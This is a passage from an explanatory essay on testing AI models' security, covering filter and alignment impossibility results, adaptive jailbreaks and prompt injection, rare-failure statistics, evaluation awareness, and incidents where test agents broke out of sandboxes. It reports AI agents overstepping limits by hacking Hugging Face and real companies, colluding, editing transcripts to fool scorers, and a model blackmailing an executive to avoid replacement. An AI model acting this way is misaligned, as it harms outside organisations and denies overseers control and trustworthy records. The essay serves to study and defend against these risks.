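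The proof depends on strong assumptions. The bad source must stay bad whatever the prompt is, and the two sources must remain distinguishable however long the text gets. Every sentence must have one true score, which assumes that the specification problem is solved. The theorem also doesn't account for filters that block replies or staff who close accounts. The researchers couldn't extract the bad source from a real model, so for their experiments they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts. A few sentences made the original model behave badly too, but the behaviours tested were traits such as disagreeableness, which are very different from producing a working weapon design. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that a long enough prompt can draw out any output that a model has some chance of producing, a claim that omits the theorem's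 conditions.

Repair may also have another side effect. In the experiments, the same model's estimated β was about five times larger after safety training than before it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out deliberately.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) study filters instead. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter therefore can't recognise every harmful program that a model might write. They concede that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. Virus scanners have much the same limitation, but people use them because they catch many viruses.

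Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. If a user has the model write its answer in a code he can read, a filter based on meaning should block the coded answer whenever it would block the plain one. But any innocent text could stand for a forbidden one in some code. A filter that has access only to the answer, and not to which codes the user can read, must therefore allow everything or block everything.

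This assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, which models in 2023 often couldn't do without extra tools. It also treats the mere possibility of a hidden meaning as a reason to block a text. A company that accepts some risk can let through a soup recipe that might be a cipher. It can also block text that nobody can read, though this would inconvenience some honest users.

Glukhov and colleagues add that a user can collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful, so even checking each answer perfectly would not catch it. They conclude that companies should treat misuse as a security problem, controlling who has access and monitoring what users do.

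Both papers rule out a guarantee under their assumptions, but neither shows how much effort an attack on a particular product would take. Critics of "penetrate and patch" in the 1970s could propose an alternative, a small kernel that reviewers check against an exact policy. That alternative doesn't suit a generative model, which is large and has no exact policy to check it against.

### Attackers who adapt

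Rerunning an old attack is a good test of a software repair that removes the cause of a flaw, but a poor test of a model's defences, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. Researchers have nevertheless tested many defences only against fixed lists of known attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found a successful attack on each of 12 recently proposed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues adapted its attacks to eight defences against prompt injection and beat each one more than half the time. These studies tested individual defences from research papers, so a company's product with several layers of defence might do better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that such testing is still limited for models that browse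 the web on a user's behalf.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets in its instructions and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The researchers tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

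The task probably explains much of that success. A secret is a known piece of text, so a program can search for it, and everyone agrees on what counts as a leak. No one could write a similar check for bad medical advice. According to Glukhov and colleagues' argument, a disguised secret might still get past the check, so 15,000 failed attempts don't prove that it is perfect.

### Spectre and internet routing

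Sinha and colleagues accept that many flaws in AI systems have no known fix, and note that over a decade of research on adversarial examples has made little progress. But they deny that this puts AI outside ordinary computer security, which also involves flaws that nobody can patch.

One example is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that became public in 2018. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces from which another program can sometimes infer secret data. Guessing makes processors much faster, so manufacturers can't simply remove it.

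Their other example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. The original protocol has no way to check these announcements, so a network can claim someone else's addresses and receive traffic meant for them. So many networks depend on the protocol that it can't be replaced.

In both cases, engineers block particular attacks where they can and add layers of protection that make new attacks harder. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also want testers to record each general type of flaw separately from the attacks that exploit it, as security catalogues already do. A company could then report that it had blocked one jailbreak without implying that it had prevented them all. Honeywell's 1973 claim that all the problems in Multics had been fixed shows why this distinction matters.

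The comparison shows that a flaw can be managed without a patch, but it doesn't solve the specification problem. Engineers know what causes Spectre and agree that a program shouldn't read another program's secrets. Registries record who holds which internet addresses, so whether a claim to an address is false doesn't depend on context. The chatbot's answer about the ferry berth has no known cause, and no agreed rule or record establishes that it is wrong regardless of context.

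### How much do layers help?

Layers work better against harmful actions than against harmful text. Suppose the port's chatbot can read hauliers' emails and release containers. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output. The port could therefore have ordinary software refuse any release that the container's owner hasn't approved. A hidden instruction in an email might still make the model attempt a release, but the software would block it. David C likewise prefers fixed safeguards outside the model, and passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

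Such limits make AI systems less useful. A chatbot with no more privileges than a stranger, for example, can't do much with an email from a stranger. The Record, a news site on computer security, reports that the person who proposed one solution admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

When the answer itself is the harm, the remaining layers of defense are mostly training, filters and monitoring, which can all miss the same attack. Three layers that each stop nine attacks in ten let through one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same rewording fools all three. *Beyond Pattern Matching* therefore argues for detectors that work in different ways instead of one stronger detector, though it also proposes such detectors.

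The best evidence that layered safeguards make attacks harder comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute, a government body that tests leading models, compared two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The experts still found one in every system they tested.

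The success rate of attacks still varies widely between companies' models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attacks with planted instructions by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent against a model from Nvidia. Even the lower rate means that about one in 43 attempts succeeded.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that security should make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. Several hours of expert work would put off most people who want a chatbot to say something shocking, but hardly a group planning a mass killing. Also, only one person has to find a jailbreak, since others can copy it. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.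 A developer that doesn't block known attacks gives up the main benefit of patching.

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok within 12 hours, according to UA.News' *US finds safeguards bypassed on four AI platforms*. They obtained information that could help someone plan an attack on people or the power grid. The companies said they had since strengthened their safeguards. Some objected that the investigators hadn't properly compared the answers with what an ordinary web search would find. The two sides disagree about how much harm the answers could do, which is another case of the specification problem.

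A shared severity scale might narrow such disagreements. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks of a model's cybersecurity safeguards. It resembles the severity scores that security testers already use, but damage is easier to define in cybersecurity than for most harmful text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will become much less of a problem, as buffer overflows have. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a part of memory than fits there. Attackers used these flaws widely in the early 2000s, until layers of protection made them harder to exploit. David C's argument makes the comparison less reassuring. He says engineers could fight both buffer overflows and SQL injection by separating data from instructions, which current language models can't reliably do.

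The two sides also differ on timing. Sinha and colleagues think AI systems are not yet tied to insecure designs as the internet is to its routing protocol, so the industry can still choose better ones. David C worries that companies are already building models into most of their applications. Websites similarly adopted databases before most of them had protection against SQL injection, and a decade of leaks followed. He suggests that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

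## What does a test that finds nothing show about a model?

A company deciding whether it can tolerate the remaining risk needs to know roughly how large that risk is, but often its testers have found no failures. In the 1970s Anderson called a system's security "unknown" after an attack on it had failed. Testers of a generative model can sometimes learn more than that, because its answers vary by chance and they can ask the same question many times.

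### The same question, asked again

The program running a text model usually picks each fragment of the reply at random, according to probabilities that the model assigns. A different fragment near the start can turn a refusal into an answer. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the program picks less likely fragments, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Even at zero, a commercial service may answer the same question differently. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains that the service handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, which slightly alters the arithmetic (quoted in Willison, 2025).

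Suppose the port's chatbot reveals when the ferry berth is unattended in a fraction p of its answers to a certain question. Each answer is safe with probability 1 − p. If the answers are independent, n of them in a row are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing on each try, a tester who asks ten times has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. The chance rises to about 10 per cent after 100 tries, 63 per cent after 1,000 and over 99 per cent after 5,000.

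*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small, openly available models on 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each question, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each question, 74 per cent of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on one answer, but Qwen failed on fewer questions after 10,000.

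Another model judged the answers, so some of the increase may come from its mistakes. A judge that wrongly labelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag about 63 per cent of the questions in such a test, even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer.

### A bound from zero failures

Now suppose a tester sends the chatbot 1,000 requests, chosen at random from the kind that users will send, and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

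(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003

If a tester makes n tries and none produces a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tries, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. That rate would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million similar requests, but this is not a forecast, because the result is also compatible with no failures at all. To bring the bound down to one failure in ten million requests, the tester would need about 30 million clean tries.

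### Why the bound doesn't fit a red team's results

The calculation needs a random sample, but red teamers choose attempts they expect to work. If 1,000 ingenious attacks fail, ordinary requests of the same kind are probably even less likely to cause harm. But the developer learns little about subjects the team never tried. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that crowdworkers and contest participants, who had little time, tended to stick to subjects where success was easy, so harder ones may have gone untested. Programs that search for effective prompts have a similar drawback. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), they can find severe failures, but their success rate no longer indicates how often the model would fail on requests chosen some other way.

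Users also phrase things in ways that testers don't. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. The worst rewording, which asked how to spread such beliefs most potently, raised the estimate to 19 per cent. A tester who had asked the original question 10,000 times would almost certainly have concluded that the model handled it safely.

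(The researchers could estimate a chance of one in a million without asking millions of times because they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. This needs access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have.)

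Attempts are rarely independent either. If a team's 1,000 attempts are 100 small variations on each of ten templates, and each template works in all its variations or in none, the team has in effect made only ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Anthropic's 2022 set of 38,961 attacks had some of this problem, since about 50 people made most of them. Failures in use can also cluster, because users copy jailbreaks that work.

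A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing on real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take random past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts the failures, and the researchers use the results to forecast failures after release. Once the model is released, the grading model counts failures in actual conversations so the researchers can check their forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

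OpenAI also keeps a set of difficult prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. Its forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming no change from the previous model.

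The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and engineers may be able to reduce those differences. The sample also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to either.

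Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, they still correctly predicted about 64 per cent of the time which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI has started to use the simulation in its pre-release safety reviews, according to a post with the same title.

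Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss a very rare failure. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate such failures from a small sample. They note that a refusal doesn't show how often the same question would succeed if it were repeated. One refused question might succeed once in 10,000 tries and another once in a billion. They call this chance the question's *elicitation probability* and study how its highest values grow as the number of questions increases.

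Suppose a developer expects 100,000 attempts to get instructions for making a poison gas, and can test 1,000.

1. A model writes questions meant to draw out the instructions, and the developer takes 1,000 of them at random.
2. For each question, the developer measures the elicitation probability p. In most of their experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which is much cheaper than asking thousands of times.
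3. The developer converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest.
4. The developer fits a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of questions that score at least ψ.
5. The developer extends the line to S = 1/100,000, reads off the score and converts it back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 questions.

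The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. It means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks −log p for the most dangerous question by the same factor. If the tenth most dangerous question in a sample of 1,000 works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the most dangerous works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the exponent has shrunk by a third. Among 10,000 questions, it should shrink by another third, from 4 to about 2.7, so the most dangerous question would work about once in 460 tries. Among 100,000, it would work about once in 60. A developer who asked each of the original 1,000 questions once would very probably have seen no failures.

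The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one question succeeds if users ask each question once. This chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ), the earlier formula with a separate probability for each question. It can be high even if each question is unlikely to succeed.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how likely the most dangerous question among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. But the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability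 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. In a smaller test that sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted three times in four whether the worst question would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

These results depend on later questions coming from the same source as the tested ones, and on attackers not changing their approach when they fail. They also depend on the pattern in the ten highest scores continuing beyond the sample, and with only ten points, an unusual sample can tilt the line. The researchers' forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. They expect the line to extend to the billions of requests that a popular service handles, but checking that would have cost too much.

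Researchers have since looked for methods that don't need the model's internal probabilities. Eshra and colleagues' program generates random prompts, keeps those that draw the worst replies and searches near them for worse ones, tracking how rare each step is. With as few as 200 requests, they could estimate how often random prompts made a model write extremely long replies. They caution that these figures are for comparing models and don't show how often real users would see the problem. Collecting realistic examples of rare failures remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples replies until some show the target behaviour and then trains the model on those.

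### When the tested model changes

Even an accurate estimate applies only to the version that was tested. ARC never received the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023. More recently, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. Anyone who relied on the evaluation of the earlier version would have underestimated the model.

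A developer may also train a model further after its release. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes an existing ability more reliable from training that creates a new one. With enough effort, testers could find an unreliable ability before release, but not one that later training creates.

Users can get more out of a model without changing it. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK institute gave six models much larger budgets of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

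| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

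On a separate set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A test with a small token budget could therefore miss what a patient attacker would achieve. The gains in mathematics are less certain, since they come from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. In half the runs, the models found out whether each answer was right. Hackers usually get such feedback, because they can see whether they have gained access, but someone following a recipe for a poison may not.

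A model's test results also depend on the program around it, often called a *scaffold* or *harness*. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote new harnesses for other models, whose parameters stayed the same. GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 0.488 to 0.750, and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash's rose from 0.761 to 0.871. The stronger model got worse at some tasks that it already did well.

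Fine-tuned models can perform worse with scaffolds they weren't trained on. *DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned coding models, and each did worse with at least one such scaffold. Using more tokens doesn't always help. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), it raised success on one security test, but on another the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some other models.

Testers have no obvious point at which to stop, because they can always try one more improvement to their methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if a developer doesn't try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, somebody may later find a technique that shows its safeguards were too weak. The paper suggests putting in more effort than an attacker would as a cautious standard, but concedes that this is probably too cautious.

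### Retesting and monitoring

Ordinary software also changes after a test, as Multics did when Honeywell replaced the computer that ran it. But on a given version of a program, an exploit usually works every time or not at all (though some depend on timing), so one attempt can often show whether a repair has stopped it.

A single retest of a model may show very little. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 100 tries and the developer retrains the model to resist it. Even if the retraining had no effect, there would be a 37 per cent chance that 100 attempts in a row would all fail. The tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate has fallen. Sinha and colleagues therefore want red teams to borrow randomised testing and develop methods aimed at rare failures.

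How testers should divide their attempts depends on what they want to know. Asking 10,000 different questions once each gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate than asking 100 questions 100 times each. But repeating questions shows which ones only occasionally get a dangerous answer, which a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues requires. After each change to the model, its instructions or its tools, a developer can rerun the same random sample to see whether the rate has moved. The developer also needs new attacks, since it may have trained the model on the old ones.

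Monitoring covers the requests that people send. OpenAI learned only through monitoring that its forecast for calculator hacking was about 20 times too low. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between successive models. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation, but the finding suggests that a figure from before release can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model. Monitoring also covers the model's behaviour outside tests, which helps if the model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them.

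A developer can't monitor copies of a model that people run on their own computers, and for the worst harms, waiting for even one recorded failure is too late. Jones and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead track the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a request produces the harmful behavior) among recent requests. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, the developer can act while the model is still refusing.

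## What changes when the system under test can notice the test or act on its own?

Anyone who estimates a model's failure rate assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Testers of computer networks could safely assume this about the machines they attacked, because a server runs a command the same way whether it comes from a tester or a real attacker. They had to hide the exercise only from the staff. A language model, however, reads everything the tester writes and has learned from text that describes many tests, so it can often work out that it is being tested.

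Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an early case in which Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long text of unrelated documents and tested whether Claude 3 Opus could retrieve it. The model found the sentence, then said that someone might have put it there as a joke or to test its attention.

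### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to ask the model. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from published tests and some from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Other researchers showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 transcripts of *alignment* tests, which check whether a model follows its developer's intentions when it has a chance not to. The model often identified the exact purpose of the test.

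But a model that can tell when it is being tested may never say so unless asked. Developers therefore also search the notes a model writes before it acts for signs that it suspects a test. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model voiced this suspicion in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated tester. It may have recognised the test in more of them without saying so.

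A third method is to look inside the model. Each layer of a model turns the text it receives into a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that test prompts get high totals and real prompts get low ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated the two kinds of prompt in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A score of 0.7 is fairly low, since it means that when a test prompt is paired with a real one, the probe ranks them in the wrong order three times in ten. Picking the best of many layers also inflates the score. Tests tend to be tidier than real requests, so a probe may pick up a difference in style that has no effect on what the model does.

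### Does a model behave differently in a test?

A test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 managed the email of a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. However, these groups depended on the model's own conclusions, so they may have differed in other ways too.

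OpenAI and Apollo Research came closer to showing a cause in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from its user, and the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's notes mentioned tests more often after the training. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited those passages to describe a test, and more common when they edited them to describe real use. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model noticing tests.

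Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with recognising a test, and the model behaved worse in some tests. By early 2026 the problem had begun to limit what outside testers could learn. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

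*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse when it recognises a test, because nothing in a simulation has consequences. A developer who knows only that its model recognises tests therefore can't tell whether the results make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An *agent*, a model that runs programs and operates other software, can act on a misjudgment of its situation, while a chatbot can only write the wrong thing. Developers measure how well agents attack computers by giving them practice targets inside a *sandbox*, an environment that should have no open path to the internet or other systems. They switch off some safeguards to see the model's full ability, so the sandbox has to provide most of the protection.

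In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a practice target. The agents were supposed to work separately and stay inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 workers of its live dataset service, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account belonging to a customer of another company.

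OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Agents joined the attack even though they had recognised in their notes that it was outside their task.

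OpenAI describes the agents as cheats looking for the solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents knew they were in a test and did not behave better because of it. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in about 7 per cent of those it examined. OpenAI reports that no attempt it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, which is hard to reconcile with METR's figure. A test of agents needs a record that the agents can't edit, just as the soldiers at Fort Irwin couldn't edit the record kept by the laser instruments.

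Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the package service as a message board, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. Staff took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing two days later. Much as in Eligible Receiver, people noticed parts of the attack but nobody with authority saw what they meant. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the alerts, so this sequence comes from the company's own account.

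OpenAI shut down the test, stopped all work on the internal model that had driven most of the attack, and removed the package service from that research environment. It now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work. It is also extending automatic monitoring of agents' notes to all models that use tools, and believes this monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. Staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

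### The incidents at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations. All six took place in tests with Irregular, a company that several AI developers hire to test their models.

The task was to find a piece of secret information on a practice network. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the models could look. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier.

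| Model | Who was harmed | What the model did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that shared its name with the fictional target; the model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems that ran its malicious software package, including a security company whose credentials it took | Noted that a real attack would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation |
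| An internal research model | A company with no connection to the test | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

In these runs, Opus 4.7 judged its situation correctly but did not change course, which shows that recognition does not always change behaviour. Mythos 5 mistook reality for a test, the opposite of the mistake researchers usually worry about. It did so partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that somebody had staged the scene.

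Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on. The company suggests that newer models may respond better, but admits that three uncontrolled cases can't establish this.

The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review and found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised closer monitoring, stricter checks on its contractors and more training to discourage models from going as far as Mythos 5 had.

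Irregular's other customers reported similar incidents. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, noted OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test, again because a fictional name matched a real domain. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked a company, and attributes this to a configuration error. Unnamed sources told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the company's internal systems. The evidence on Google is much weaker. According to a one-line summary by Enterprise DNA, Google confirmed that Gemini left its test environment in May and reached three companies' systems, but the summary doesn't identify the companies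 or link the test to Irregular.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff checked whether the fictional company's name belonged to a real company but missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave addresses inside the practice network, and models left that network in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Such runs are hard to spot because every log from a hacking test is full of attacks. Irregular traces its customers' later disclosures to a single scenario, although Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios. The Record complained that the company had not stated the total number of incidents.

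Irregular disabled the scenario and now plans to recheck names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. The company, whose business is attacking other people's systems, is also setting up an internal red team to challenge its own assumptions about containment.

### Why written rules are not enough

Rules of engagement work on human testers because testers understand the rules, accept them and know what could happen if they break them. Some overstep anyway, as Marcinko's men did at Seal Beach, but a tester who finds himself in a stranger's database has strong reasons to stop and phone someone. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that the usual list of targets and exclusions assumes the test environment behaves as both sides expect. At Irregular it didn't, so even a perfectly clear contract would not have kept the attack from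 reaching a real company.

An agent can fail to understand the limits of an exercise or fail to accept them. Mythos 5 seems to have misunderstood them, since it decided that the public internet was part of the exercise. Many of OpenAI's agents understood that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway.

Better instructions would still help. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope. In tests after its own incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems. But a hundredfold reduction, applied evenly in July, would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers. One agent had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and passed them to the rest. The agents may also have recognised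 that they were being tested when OpenAI measured the reduction.

Training may reduce the tendency to cheat as well. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's measurements of how often models gamed a task instead of completing it. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison covers only 25 scenarios. Even at the lowest rate, a model would try to cheat about 80 times in 10,000 similar runs.

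A developer therefore needs live monitoring, a way to halt every run at once, and barriers that hold even if the agent ignores its instructions, and the agent shouldn't be able to change any of these. Traditional penetration testers worried mainly about damaging the target, but people testing an agent also have to protect everyone else from it. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called for federal containment requirements, testing standards and duties to disclose such incidents.

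Containment has drawbacks, though. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it would underestimate what they could do with the model. A sealed environment is also easier to recognise as artificial, which makes the model's behaviour in it less informative. But if a developer makes the test more realistic to prevent this, the model has fewer ways to distinguish the practice target from a real company.

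### How far does the comparison with insiders go?

The most similar older problem is the *insider threat*, an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. The malicious user who worried Anderson's panel in 1972 was one example. OpenAI's agents likewise began with credentials the company had given them. The standard defences carry over well: giving each person only the access the job requires, keeping systems separate, and recording what people do in logs they can't change.

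Other defences against insiders work less well for AI models. Employers check a new employee's past and rely on the fear of dismissal or prison, but a model has no career or criminal record. Investigators look for motives such as a grudge or a debt, but in July a task the agents couldn't complete was enough to prompt their behaviour. Some companies require two people to approve a dangerous action, on the assumption that both are unlikely to be corrupt. But two copies of one model may share the same fault, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents recruited one another.

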